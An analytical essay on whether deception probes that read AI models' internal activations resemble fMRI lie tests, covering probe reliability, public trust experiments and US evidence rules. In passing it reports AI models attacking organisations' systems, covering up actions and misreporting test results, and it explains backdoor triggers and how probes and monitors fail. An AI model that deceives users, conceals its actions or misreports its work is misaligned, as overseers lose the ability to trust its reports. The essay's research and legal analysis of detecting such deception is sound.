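Volunteers in fMRI studies lied because researchers told them to, and most deception probes are trained on models that were also told to lie. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained on one family of models also detected deception in two others and worked across languages. This suggests that different models represent deception in similar ways, but the models were small and all the lies were instructed. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* leaves open whether probes work on AI agents that plan and use tools over many steps, the setting in which models have broken into other organisations' systems.

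Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether prompts from a standard honesty test looked like ones they would receive in real use. The larger and newer models judged most of them unrealistic, and far less plausible than prompts from real users. The researchers acknowledge that the question itself may have made the models more likely to call a prompt unrealistic.

They also examined a test that asked a model a multiple-choice question about viruses. The user said that a correct answer would help to build a biological weapon, and asked for a single letter in reply. A wrong letter counted as deception. Google's Gemma 3 often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so to disrupt the user's plan, so it was hardly trying to deceive the user. The test's makers have since toned down the prompt.

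AI researchers are better placed to close this gap than neuroscientists were. Nobody in Laken's studies was as old as Semrau, but a developer can test a probe on the accused model itself, using conversations with real users. These conversations provide plenty of data, but the developer usually doesn't know which replies were deceptive.

### Testers with a stake

Laken's company sold the lie test that he wanted courts to accept, whereas an AI developer that examines its own model sells the model. The developer is more like a defendant who owns the scanner. It will usually want to clear the model, though it may also gain from catching deception, since doing so shows that its safety research works. The UK's AI Security Institute and other outside groups have published much less favorable results for probes, mostly on models that anyone can download.

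An honest tester can still get a biased result, because testing involves many choices, such as which layer to read and where to set the threshold. Laken got a passing result by scanning Semrau again. Rerunning a probe on the same activations would give a developer the same result, but the developer could try ten probes and publish only the one that cleared the model. If each probe misses 20% of lies and their errors are unrelated, there is about an 89% chance that at least one of the ten will miss a given lie. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers report such choices, but acknowledges that its method can't stop anyone from framing a question to favour the explanation they prefer.

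### Exact recordings and repeat runs

One neuroscientist estimates that a voxel contains about 5.5 million neurons. Some of the active ones may be suppressing others. Blood flow can also change without neurons firing. Science News describes an experiment in which blood rushed into a visual area of monkeys' brains when they expected a dot that never appeared, although the neurons there did not fire.

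An activation is a number the network itself computes with, not a stand-in for one. Running the model again on the same text with the same settings should give practically the same activations, so two experts can check each other's figures. By contrast, Laken blamed the "deceptive" result of Semrau's second brain scan partly on Semrau's tiredness. Experts can also change one word of the model's prompt, or generate a thousand replies to see how often it says something false.

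But an exact recording does not settle what the numbers mean. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained the same feature-finding algorithm more than once on the same model and data, changing only its random starting point. In one case with about 131,000 features, only 30% appeared in both runs. Two experts with identical recordings could therefore produce largely different lists of features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that features are a useful way to break down activations, but not a complete list of what the model really uses. Relying only on features that reappear in repeated searches would be a sensible precaution.

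The other limitation is that only someone with the model has these advantages. If Claude attacks a company's systems, the company can keep a log of what Claude did, but it can't compute the activations. A lab with a volunteer's scan can give the whole recording to an opposing expert. A developer could hand over the activations from one reply, but the other side could not use them to rerun the model, change a state or find out how often the same reading occurs in honest replies. Repeating a run later also requires the exact version of the model and everything it had read. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of the models it retires, so it should at least be able to rerun its own models.

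### Changing an internal state

Interventions can show whether an internal state affects a model's output, which an fMRI scan can't do for a brain region. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a worked example of how interventions can mislead, which is easy to adapt to the case of deception.

Suppose two parts inside a model, A and B, both switch on whenever the model has done something forbidden, and either one is enough to make it leave the forbidden step out of its report. Switching off only one of them doesn't change the report, because the other still works. Testing each part this way therefore wrongly suggests that it has nothing to do with the concealment. A researcher could discover A's role by switching it on when the model has done nothing forbidden and seeing that the model now leaves out a harmless step.

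Nobody knows in advance which parts of a large network duplicate each other. If altering a feature changes the model's behaviour, that is good evidence that the feature matters. But a lack of change is poor evidence that it doesn't matter, because another part may be doing the same job. This is a problem for a developer who wants to clear a model by showing that a suspicious feature has no effect.

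It can also be unclear what an effect means. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) found that a pattern that reveals deception is not always one that can be changed to prevent it. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) tested two families of models in guessing games and simulated stock trading. Some behaviour that looked deceptive arose without the mechanism that would have made it deception. Other interventions showed that what the recipient knows can affect a model's preference for misleading them, which is better evidence of a strategy than of a habit. But Shkolnikov argues that evidence of a deceptive mechanism does not establish that the model was the agent of the deception, because the goal might have come from elsewhere, such as its instructions.

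### When a model's account of itself is evidence

After an incident, developers often ask the model why it acted as it did. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, proposes conditions under which a model's statement about itself can count as evidence of its internal states:

1. The answer stays the same when researchers reframe the question, even if the new wording assumes the opposite.
2. The "I" in the answer refers to the system that produced it.
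3. Either training did not install the answer as a standard response, or the answer depends on an internal state. To show this dependence, researchers have to identify the state by something other than the answers themselves, and show that changing it while the prompt stays the same changes the answer.

Šekrst asked small models about consciousness. A version of OLMo 2, whose training data is public, denied being conscious in 23 of 25 replies to a plain question, but claimed to be conscious in 19 of 25 when the prompt told it to ignore its guidelines. The phrase "as an AI language model" appears about 2,700 times per billion tokens in the example dialogues used to turn such models into assistants, and never in the 383 billion tokens of an older collection of general text. Neither the denials nor the claims meet the conditions, so neither are evidence of whether the model is conscious.

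The last condition also excludes a common type of experiment. Researchers subtract the average activations during denials of consciousness from those during claims of it, then add the difference to the model, which makes it claim consciousness more often. This only shows that adding the pattern associated with saying yes makes the model say yes, which is circular in much the same way as the fMRI papers. A deception detector built from the difference between a model's confessions and denials would have the same flaw.

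Šekrst does not discuss the security incidents, but the conditions can be applied to them. One Claude model later said it had taken its target to be part of an exercise. Anthropic could use unrelated conversations to find how the model represents real and simulated targets, switch it from one representation to the other without changing the prompt, and see whether its account changes. If the account changes, it depends on what the model represented when it was asked, though that may differ from what it represented during the attack. The same standard would apply if the model had confessed.

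Meeting the standard seems possible. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, Lindsey inserted the pattern for a known concept into a model's activations and asked whether it noticed anything. According to Šekrst, the most capable models identified the concept correctly about 20% of the time and almost never reported one when none had been inserted. Williams and colleagues cite a later analysis arguing that the models could detect a change, but that the experiment doesn't show they had direct access to its content. If a model can only detect a change, its reports about its own motives would be poor evidence.

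### Models built to deceive

AI researchers can train a model to conceal something and then test whether their methods detect it. Neuroscientists can tell a volunteer to steal a ring, but they can't give someone a secret habit and then check whether a scanner finds it. The AI test cases are closer to real deception than a mock theft is in one respect, because the conversation contains no instruction to lie.

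Deception that researchers build into a model may not resemble deception that arises by itself. Smith and colleagues discuss models that researchers trained to misbehave only when a trigger phrase appears. Later work on the same models suggests that they may simply react to the phrase, like the model that gives wrong answers to anyone named Alice.

The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* tested probes designed for 16 types of deception, and the matching probe ranked in the top three for only eight types. But many probes detected several types well, so they may have picked up something the types share. If natural deception shares it too, practising on built-in cases will help. Researchers can only find out by testing detectors on natural cases that they have confirmed in some other way, and they have few of these.

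### Which respects carry over

| Weakness of brain-scan lie tests | Does it apply to evidence from inside a model? |
| --- | --- |
| The pattern may not mean "lying" | Yes, and whether a model can lie at all is also in dispute |
| Searching widely produces false findings | Yes, but comparison with random networks can expose some of them |
| The tester has a stake in the result | Yes, especially when only the developer has the model |
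| The measurement is indirect and hard to repeat | No, for anyone who has the model |
| The method can't show what causes the behaviour | No, though an effect may have several explanations |
| Researchers tested it on artificial lies | Yes at present, but developers could test it on real conversations |
| Nobody has realistic cases with a known answer | Undecided, because built-in deception may differ from the natural kind |

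Measurements from inside an AI model are much better than a brain scan's, but inferring from them that the model is "deceptive" is no safer, and more exact recordings won't change that. Researchers don't yet know whether interventions and purpose-built models can make the inference safer. The answer depends mainly on whether the deception they build into models resembles the deception they are worried about.

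## Would the public over-trust evidence from inside a model?

Most people will hear about evidence from inside a model through a sentence in the news, such as "researchers looked inside the chatbot and found deception". They won't know how often the method is wrong, or how the researchers got from a pattern of activations to the word "deception". In several recent experiments, people trusted an AI system more after seeing technical material that gave them no good reason to. But that material usually made the AI look good, and there is much less evidence on how people respond to unfavorable findings, such as that a model lied.

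### A chart computed from activations

The closest experiment is reported in *Neural Transparency*, a paper from the MIT Media Lab (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025). Eighty American adults each designed a chatbot to give emotional support. They wrote its instructions, predicted how empathetic, honest or funny it would be, and said how much they trusted it. Then 42 saw a chart of their chatbot's personality, while 38 saw only definitions of the traits. Everyone had 10 minutes to talk to their chatbot and could revise its instructions.

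The researchers built the chart much as others build a deception probe. For empathy, they compared a small language model's activations when it was told to be compassionate with its activations when it was told to be detached, and scored each new chatbot along the direction that separated the two. They did the same for seven other traits, including toxicity, sycophancy (flattering the user) and a tendency to make things up. The chart showed each trait as a wedge around a picture of the chatbot, with longer wedges for stronger traits.

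After the conversation, people who had seen the chart rated their trust in the chatbot at 5.60 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.13 for the others (p = .042). They didn't feel any better able to predict what it would do, and they revised their instructions about as often. The chatbots in the two groups also ended up with similar scores on every trait, so if the chart did raise trust, it wasn't because those chatbots had better traits. The experiment can't show whether the people with the chart trusted their chatbots too much or the others trusted theirs too little.

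The evidence that the chart raised trust is weak. People in the chart group reported slightly more trust before they saw it, and their trust did not grow significantly more than the other group's (p = .437). Trust after the conversation was the only one of ten survey measures on which the groups differed with a p-value below .05. Ten independent comparisons with no real differences would produce at least one such result about 40% of the time. An experiment of this size also has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is at least 0.6 standard deviations, whereas irrelevant brain information raises ratings by about 0.25.

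People liked the chart, rating its helpfulness 5.98 out of 7 and their wish to see it again 6.05. But some of the scores were much less reliable than others. In a check with instructions written to produce a trait at five different strengths, the intended strength explained 73% to 90% of the variation in the scores for traits such as empathy and toxicity, but only 34% for making things up. Each trait's label showed a percentage but not how reliable it was.

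The chart was mildly bad news for some people, who had expected their chatbots to be more honest and less sycophantic than the scores indicated. One user asked for honesty, saw on the chart that the chatbot gave it little priority, and then received false information. But no chatbot registered as toxic, so nobody saw an alarming chart.

### Accurate but irrelevant detail

Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, tested reactions to a model that nobody should trust. "Trust junk" is material that makes an AI system seem trustworthy but has no bearing on whether it is. Their model used only race and gender to predict whether law graduates would pass the bar exam. It predicted that every Black man would fail and everyone else would pass. It was right 93.7% of the time, less often than if it had predicted a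 pass for everyone (94.8%).

The researchers showed 83 online volunteers the model's predictions for eight candidates and asked whether each candidate would pass. One group saw only the candidate's profile, the prediction and some basic information about the model, including the name of the prestigious university where computer scientists developed it. A second group also saw accuracy statistics. A third group saw all of this and charts comparing the candidate's scores with other people's, as well as short profiles of similar candidates.

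The volunteers given the most detail agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the rest, and were more likely to follow it when it was wrong. They scored 25.3 on a trust questionnaire, compared with 16.8 for the group given the least detail. In that group, 12 of 28 people mentioned possible problems with race or gender, more than in any other group. Nobody fully worked out how the model made its predictions.

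This is better evidence of over-trust than the chatbot experiment, because the researchers built the model and knew that it deserved no trust. However, some of the detail was misleading, and Correll and his colleagues deliberately left out the statistics that would have exposed the bias. The profiles of similar candidates showed their real exam results instead of the model's predictions. This hid the model's prediction that every Black man would fail. So selective evidence may have misled the volunteers, regardless of any respect they had for technical detail. Accuracy statistics alone did not significantly raise trust, and the groups did not differ significantly on three of the four direct questions about bias and ethics.

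A developer that wanted to clear a model could select evidence in the same way, publishing accurate readings of hundreds of harmless features and leaving out the few that looked suspicious. Readers would have no way of noticing the omission.

### Explanations of right and wrong answers

An explanation causes over-trust if it makes people accept wrong answers as well as right ones. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed each of 125 high-school graduates a language model's answers to eight problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Half the answers were wrong, and few of the participants could have solved the problems themselves. Participants earned 25 cents for each answer they judged correctly. They were split into five groups of 25, and each group saw different material with the answers.

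| Material shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that the model's reasoning and one-sided arguments are persuasive but not informative, but their figures support a milder conclusion. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 percentage points and of right answers by about 14. People who saw no explanation were the worst at telling right answers from wrong ones. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so even the gap between 58.0% and 46.9% could be due to chance.

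The volunteers' opinions of the explanations are more relevant to evidence from inside a model. In 83% of cases, they said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model had written it afterwards. They said the same of the original model's written reasoning in only 56.5% of cases. They accepted 86.7% of the answers when they found that reasoning helpful and 35.6% when they didn't. A list of active features would be harder to follow than written reasoning, so the public's reaction may depend largely on how someone else describes it.

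Explanations can also help people catch an AI's mistakes. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment with questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. People who saw only the AI's prediction answered 48.5% of the questions correctly, while those who also saw an explanation by a language model answered 72.5% correctly. When the AI was wrong, people with the explanation still answered correctly 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% for those without it. Showing people the probabilities behind the predictions did not help; their accuracy was 47.0%.

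One possible reason for the difference is that an LSAT question contains everything needed to check an argument about it. High-school graduates can't check an argument about advanced physics as easily, and hardly anyone can check a statement about a model's activations.

People do seem to notice some bad arguments. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 589 people judged news headlines with help from an AI. When the AI classified a headline wrongly, it misled people more if it added a deceptive explanation than if it gave only the classification. Deceptive explanations were also more persuasive than honest ones. But people found explanations less credible when the logic was invalid, and those explanations did less damage. Noticing invalid logic would do little to protect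 people against a mistaken claim about a model's internals, since "the deception feature was active, so the model was being deceptive" sounds logical. The claim can still be wrong if the label misdescribes the feature or if the feature is often active in honest replies.

### Reasons for saying no

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in which 228 people screened entries to a real competition. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, 2025) adds that 72 were experts and 156 were community volunteers, and that the 48 entries proposed ways to make health care fairer around the world. Some evaluators worked alone. Others received a recommendation from the language model GPT-4 to pass or reject each entry, with or without written reasons.

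Over 3,002 decisions, evaluators with AI help were 19% more likely to side with the AI's recommendation, especially when the AI recommended rejecting an entry. They were also 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry than evaluators who worked alone, according to Harvard D3, a research institute that summarised the experiment. The evaluators followed the AI more when its reasons were persuasive and consistent across the judging criteria.

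Accounts of the experiment agree that adding reasons to the AI's recommendation did not improve decisions, but they differ on whether it made them worse. In the 2025 version, people with AI help made better decisions than people working alone, whether or not the AI gave reasons. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, which summarizes what appears to be a 2026 version, reports that only the recommendation without reasons brought decisions closer to those of a panel of four experts. In that account, adding reasons removed the improvement because people rejected more of the entries that the experts thought should go forward. Okoone is a consultancy, and its summary is a weaker source than the conference paper.

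The reasons in this experiment had the most influence when they were negative, so a developer's report that explains why a model was lying might influence people more than one that explains why it wasn't. But evaluators lose nothing by rejecting a competition entry, and they expect to reject most entries. Someone who relies on a chatbot every day would have to give something up if they believed an accusation against it.

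### Numbers and newcomers

People trusted numbers about AI too much even before chatbots became common. In *The Who in XAI* (XAI stands for explainable AI), Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2021) showed people three robots that crossed a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch food. The robots moved identically, but one explained its actions in words, another described them without giving reasons, and the third displayed the numbers that determined its choices. People with and without a background in AI showed "unwarranted faith in numbers", and those with one were more prone to it. Postgraduate training in neuroscience seemed to protect people from being swayed by irrelevant brain information, but training in AI may not do the same for numbers about AI.

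In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people the charts that analysts use to explain an AI system's predictions, with and without a plain-language commentary by a language model. The commentary raised people's sense of understanding by 0.35 points and their trust by 0.26 points on five-point scales, and people with the least experience of such charts gained most. People rated their own understanding, so the result doesn't show that they understood any better. Each person also saw charts both with and without commentary, and this kind of comparison produced larger effects in the brain experiments.

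### Reassuring and alarming findings

Too much faith in evidence from inside a model would raise trust in the model if the evidence suggested it was honest, and lower trust if the evidence suggested it wasn't. People could then keep relying on a model that misleads them or turn against one that did nothing wrong.

Most of the experiments tested something close to reassurance. The extra detail about the bar exam model made it look thorough, the arguments about the exam problems mostly supported the AI's answer, and the commentaries on charts explained predictions without criticising them. The results suggest that people may be too easily reassured, but they can't show how people would respond to an accusation.

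*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) tested how people responded to two kinds of biased model, one that used a protected characteristic directly and one that discriminated indirectly, through the university a person had attended. When researchers disclosed and explained the indirect bias, people had less confidence in the system, felt less safe relying on it and became more wary of it. Disclosing and explaining the direct bias mostly made no difference, perhaps because people could already see it.

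Deception is more like the indirect bias, since users usually can't see it, so the result is some evidence that people would take a well-explained finding of deception seriously. But the bias was real, so participants were right to become wary. Showing over-trust would require giving people false alarms, which the experiment didn't do.

The closest test of how people would respond to a false alarm is still the mock trial in which a brain-scan lie test led to more guilty verdicts. A few questions from a lawyer removed that effect. A company's finding about its own model may go unchallenged for longer, because outsiders can't examine the model's activations.

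Ordinary statistics could also mislead people in either direction. In the example of a million replies, a newspaper could truthfully report 10,000 suspicious replies, even though fewer than 1% of them were deceptive. The company could truthfully answer that more than 99.99% of the replies that passed were honest.

### Reasons people might dismiss the evidence

People may not believe that a language model can lie. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*, Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025) asked 470 American adults without specialist knowledge how far language models possess 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions and remembering things. Participants who had watched no video beforehand gave an average rating of 2.44 out of 7. Someone who thinks a chatbot has no intentions could dismiss "the model tried to mislead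 its user" as a figure of speech or as marketing. But the average includes capacities such as feeling tired, so people may well rate models higher than 2.44 on having intentions.

These beliefs can change quickly. People who watched a video of less than five minutes presenting language models as companions gave an average rating of 2.76, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. Companies that sell chatbots as companions may therefore make their customers more likely to believe a later accusation of lying. In a follow-up with 604 people, the videos had little effect on how much people relied on a model's answers, except that those who had watched a video presenting models as machines relied less on answers that contradicted themselves.

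Attachment to a product can also lead people to reject bad news about it. People in the MIT experiment had designed their own chatbots, and they overestimated how honest and encouraging these were by more than one standard deviation, compared with the scores from the activations. Users of a popular chatbot may overrate it in the same way. Part of the gap may come from how the researchers converted people's ratings to the scale of the scores, and the scores are an imperfect measure of honesty.

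Distrust of AI would not necessarily make people ignore evidence from inside a model. Someone who distrusts AI companies has reason to doubt a developer that clears its own model, but will probably believe an accusation against the model more readily. In the neuroscience experiments, people likewise accepted or rejected the same study depending on whether it suited their views. A critic and a fan of the same chatbot could each over-trust the findings they like and dismiss the others.

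When experts disagree in public, readers who can't judge the argument may ignore both sides. For example, one researcher might say that a feature inside a model proves deception, while another says that it only responds to fiction about deception. Ignoring both would be reasonable if the evidence were evenly balanced, but a mistake if one side had much better evidence. In mock trials, pointing out the flaws in weaker research helped jurors tell it from stronger research, but newspaper reports seldom have room to do this.

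Opposite errors can cancel in an average. Suppose a reading from inside a model should raise everyone's estimate of the chance that the model lied from 50% to 75%. If half the public moves to 95% and the other half to 55%, the average is 75%, although everyone is wrong by 20 percentage points. Researchers who looked only at the average would conclude that people had judged the evidence correctly.

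### The missing experiment

None of these experiments showed people a finding, drawn from a model's activations, that the model had deceived someone. Karny and colleagues described their own as one of the first to put such methods into a tool for ordinary users, so this kind of research is very new. An experiment on findings of deception could work as follows:

1. Volunteers read about a real dispute over a model that researchers have trained to conceal something, so that the right answer is known. For example, a coding assistant says that all the tests passed when two of them failed. Volunteers estimate the chance that it lied and did not simply make a mistake. They also say how often they use AI and how far they trust it.
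2. The researchers randomly assign each volunteer to see the result of one of three tests. One compares the assistant's statement with its written record. Another is a probe's reading, described in words. The remaining one is the same reading with a coloured picture of the network.
3. Some volunteers learn that the test flagged the statement as a lie, and others that the statement passed.
4. The researchers give the test's error rates, which are the same for all three tests. For some volunteers the test is useful, and for others it is worthless.
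5. Volunteers estimate the chance of a lie again and say whether they would go on using the assistant. Half of them then read an independent expert's criticism of the test and give a final estimate.

The worthless test would show over-trust most clearly. If it flags half of all lies and half of all honest statements, its result should not change anyone's estimate of whether the assistant lied. A useful test might catch 90% of lies and wrongly flag 30% of honest statements. Someone who thought a lie was 50% likely should then move to 75% after a flag and to 12.5% after a pass. Many people are bad at this arithmetic, so a wrong estimate would not prove that they trusted the evidence more because it came from inside a model. Comparing it with the written record would help test this. If people move to 75% when the written record counts against the assistant and to 85% when an equally accurate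 probe does, the extra 10 points come from where the evidence was found.

Each volunteer should see only one kind of test, because newspaper readers rarely see two side by side. The researchers would also need to use several disputes, since the effect of irrelevant brain text varied from one finding to another. They should report results separately for people who like AI and people who distrust it, so that opposite errors don't cancel out.

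The experiment would have to be large. Irrelevant brain information changes ratings by 0.25 standard deviations on average, and each group needs about 250 people for an 80% chance of detecting a difference that size. When researchers asked people how convinced they were, the effect was only 0.09, which would take more than 1,900 people per group to detect with the same probability. Correll and colleagues had at most 28 people in a group.

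Some volunteers could also explain in writing, before their second estimate, how the reading shows that the assistant lied. This exercise has made people less impressed by jargon, and it might help volunteers notice that only the probe's label connects the reading to a lie.

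## Would a court or a regulator accept evidence from inside a model?

As of November 2026, no lawyer seems to have offered a court a reading of a model's activations, and no official inquiry seems to have relied on one. If a lawyer does, a US federal judge will probably treat the reading as expert evidence and apply Rule 702, as judges did to Semrau's brain scans. The judge would have good grounds to stop an expert from testifying that "the model lied", but might allow a narrower statement about what a probe measured and how often the probe is wrong. A government agency or a legislature could hear either statement.

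### What the court would have to decide

Nobody can sue a model, and a model cannot take the oath that US courts require of witnesses. Someone harmed by a chatbot's false statement would sue the company that built or sold it, and the case would probably turn on one of these questions:

- Was the product defective?
- Did the company make false claims about it?
- What did the company know about the problem, and when?

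Suppose a chatbot tells a patient to take ten times the right dose of a medicine. US courts have not settled whether a chatbot counts as a product. If it does, the patient generally has to show that it was unreasonably dangerous and that this caused her injury. She does not have to show that it meant to mislead her. A probe might still help her by showing that the company had a practical way to catch the reply before she saw it.

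Under US consumer law, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against advertising that is likely to mislead reasonable customers, even if the company didn't intend to. If a company advertises that its assistant never deceives users, readings from inside the model are relevant to whether that claim is true. A developer might also have to defend a probe's detection rate in court if it kept advertising the figure after other researchers had corrected it downwards.

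A probe's results can help show what the company knew even if the probe does not work. An internal email reporting that a probe had flagged 3% of replies to patients would show that the company had a warning. A judge could admit the email for that purpose alone, without deciding whether the probe detects lies, and tell the jurors not to use it for anything else, though they might not follow that instruction. The company would then want to argue that its own probe was too unreliable to act on, which would be awkward if it had published papers praising the probe.

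### No witness to judge

In *Wilson*, Judge Miller refused the scan because jurors decide for themselves whether a witness is truthful. That reasoning depends on jurors being able to watch the witness and understand the witness's motives from their own lives. They have no such experience of a model's activations, so an expert would be telling them something they could not have worked out. Justice Thomas made the same point about DNA evidence when he contrasted it with the polygraph. People who want fellow citizens, not a machine, to decide whom to believe would also have less to object to, because a probe of a model isn't a test of whether a person is truthful. Jurors would still decide whether to believe the company's engineers and executives when they testified.

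The objection could return if a lawyer offered the model's own account of what it did, such as Claude's later statements that it had thought its target was part of an exercise. The rule against second-hand statements exists so that lawyers can cross-examine the person who made them. Jesse Furman, the federal judge who chairs the committee on the rules of evidence, notes that nobody can cross-examine an AI process, so that rule probably does not apply (Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). His committee treats this as a reliability problem instead. Šekrst argues that only interpretability research could show that such an account depends on the model's internal states. A lawyer might therefore offer a probe to support the model's account, much as Semrau offered scans to support his testimony.

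### Rule 702 after the 2023 amendment

Since December 2023, Rule 702 has explicitly required whoever offers an expert to show the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets each of the rule's requirements. This was already the law, but Furman explains that many courts had treated the requirements as questions about how much weight the jury should give the evidence. A judge who is evenly torn about a probe's reliability now clearly has to exclude the evidence. The judge only has to decide whether the expert's method of detecting a lie is probably reliable, not whether the model lied.

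The amendment also changed the last requirement, so the expert's opinion itself must now reflect a reliable application of the method to the facts of the case. The committee explained that an opinion has to stay within what the method can support, and that forensic experts should not claim complete certainty when their method is subjective. Laken's description of a passing scan as "100% accurate" is the kind of claim the committee had in mind.

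A deception probe would fare very differently on the different parts of the rule.

**Help to the jury.** The testimony has to bear on something the jury must decide. In a defect case, the model's internal state may not matter if a log already shows that its statement was false. A probe would be more useful if the parties dispute why the model said something false. For example, a company may call the falsehoods random errors, while the plaintiff says the model produces them whenever the truth would disappoint the user.

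To have sufficient facts or data, the expert needs activations from the exact version of the model that the plaintiff used, along with everything the model had read in the conversation at issue. The examples used to train the probe should also resemble that conversation. A plaintiff's expert without access to the model would not meet this requirement, however good the method.

**Testing.** Researchers can test a probe on thousands of replies from models with known secrets, so Stranch's doubt that anyone could test the method matters much less here. But Alexander (2026), a writer on the Drug and Device Law blog, points out that with AI the first question is what is being tested, such as the algorithm, the training data or the whole system. A deception probe's label also needs testing.

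**Peer review.** Researchers have published many studies of probes on models that anyone can download, and other scientists have checked some of this work, as the correction to the 2025 probe shows. Alexander argues that credible peer review requires access to the algorithm, the weights and the training data. Outsiders can't review a private probe on a private model in this way.

**Error rates and standards.** Researchers have far more data on a probe's error rates than Laken had on his test's, but the rates vary widely, even between business customers and free-account users of the Bird Labs model. A court would need the rate for conversations like the disputed one. Researchers also have no agreed procedure for choosing which layer to read, where to set the threshold or how many probes to try.

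**General acceptance.** *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of interpretability research, reports that the methods have had little use outside research and that findings which reflect a model's real computations are hard to distinguish from stories people impose on them. The developers' own caveats would also weaken the case for the methods, as those of Laken's collaborators weakened Semrau's. Someone challenging Anthropic's readings could quote the company's warning about its tool for describing activations. Most researchers would probably accept that probes can detect some kinds of lie in some models, but far fewer would accept that a probe's reading proves that a particular model deceived a particular user.

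**Reliable application**

According to *Unboxing the Black Box*, what an internal pattern represents can change between layers of a model and between versions saved during training. A probe that worked on one version may therefore be unreliable on another, so the expert would have to retest it on the version in dispute.

For now, this probably rules out testimony that a model lied in ordinary use. An expert with access to the right version of the model could perhaps testify that its activations during the disputed reply resembled those during known lies, and that about 1% of honest replies show the same resemblance. In states that still use the *Frye* test, the requirement of general acceptance could by itself exclude even that testimony.

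No single ruling is likely to settle the matter. Alexander expects courts to judge each AI application separately in each context, which they don't do with DNA analysis. *AI Takes the Stand*, an article for lawyers who handle white-collar cases, reports that courts applying Rule 702 to expert testimony that relies on AI have so far reached mixed results, with some judges excluding the testimony.

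### Misleading the jury under Rule 403

One of the three objections to Semrau's scans under Rule 403 was that they gave no result for any single answer. A probe avoids this objection because it can score each reply. The other two, that the testing was secret and that it bolstered a party's own story, would apply mainly to a developer that tests its own model.

The word "deceptive" may be a bigger danger than the science, because jurors who hear it may picture malice and hold that against the company even where the only legal question is whether the product was safe. A judge could have the expert say instead that "the score was above the threshold", and could admit the score but exclude a coloured picture of the network. Rule 403 also lets a judge exclude evidence that needlessly repeats other evidence. A judge might find the readings from Mythos Preview's cover-ups repetitive, since the transcripts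 already pointed to the same conclusion.

Rule 403 favours admission, and nobody has shown that jurors over-trust evidence from inside a model. A judge would therefore have no strong reason under Rule 403 to exclude probe evidence altogether if it passes Rule 702. The risk of misleading jurors does not arise in a trial without a jury.

### The proposed rule on AI evidence

Rule 702 covers an AI system's output when an expert relies on it. It does not clearly apply when a lawyer gives the output to the jury directly, or through a witness who, in Furman's example, merely "pressed the button" on a facial recognition program. Furman's committee has worked on AI since October 2023, according to *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, a Texas Law Review essay. The committee proposed a new Rule 707 to close this gap. Under the proposed rule, machine-generated evidence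 offered without an expert would have to meet Rule 702's requirements if the same evidence from a person would count as expert testimony.

The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the draft, with the Justice Department dissenting, and took public comments from 15 August 2025 to 16 February 2026 (National Law Review, *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*). It held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to the papers for its May 2026 meeting (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026).

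In comments on the rule, the American Association for Justice argued that it could make it harder to admit evidence that courts routinely accept, such as location data and surveillance footage. Others feared that the cost of technical experts would favour rich litigants. Furman reports that a few commenters saw no problem to solve yet, while the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

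On 7 May 2026 the committee settled on a new draft but decided that specialists in technology and law should examine it before it advanced. The draft covers "artificial intelligence" instead of "machine-generated" evidence and requires a party to give the other side notice. It normally requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result, but lets a judge accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. In June the parent committee sent the proposal back for further study. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that a rule in any form was more than three years from taking effect.

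The specialists met the committee in Boston on 15 October. Lawyers for Civil Justice (LCJ), a coalition of corporations and defence lawyers, had described the meeting's purpose in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* as deciding whether the rule was necessary and how to write it. *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026), an account of the meeting by the law firm Baker Botts, says the panellists struggled to separate "AI-generated" conclusions from ordinary uses of software. The committee also seemed split over a companion rule on deepfakes, perhaps because only 15 of 931 judges in a survey had encountered a deepfake challenge. On 3 November, Overley (2026) wrote in *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project. Rule 707 remains a draft, and a deception probe would still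 have to satisfy Rule 702.

### Evidence by an AI and evidence about an AI

Rule 707 covers an AI system's conclusions about the world, such as whether a face on a video is the defendant's. In a lawsuit over a chatbot's false statement, nobody offers the statement as true. The jury assesses it as an event, like a skid in a case about brakes, so the plaintiff has to show that the log of the conversation is genuine, not that the chatbot is reliable.

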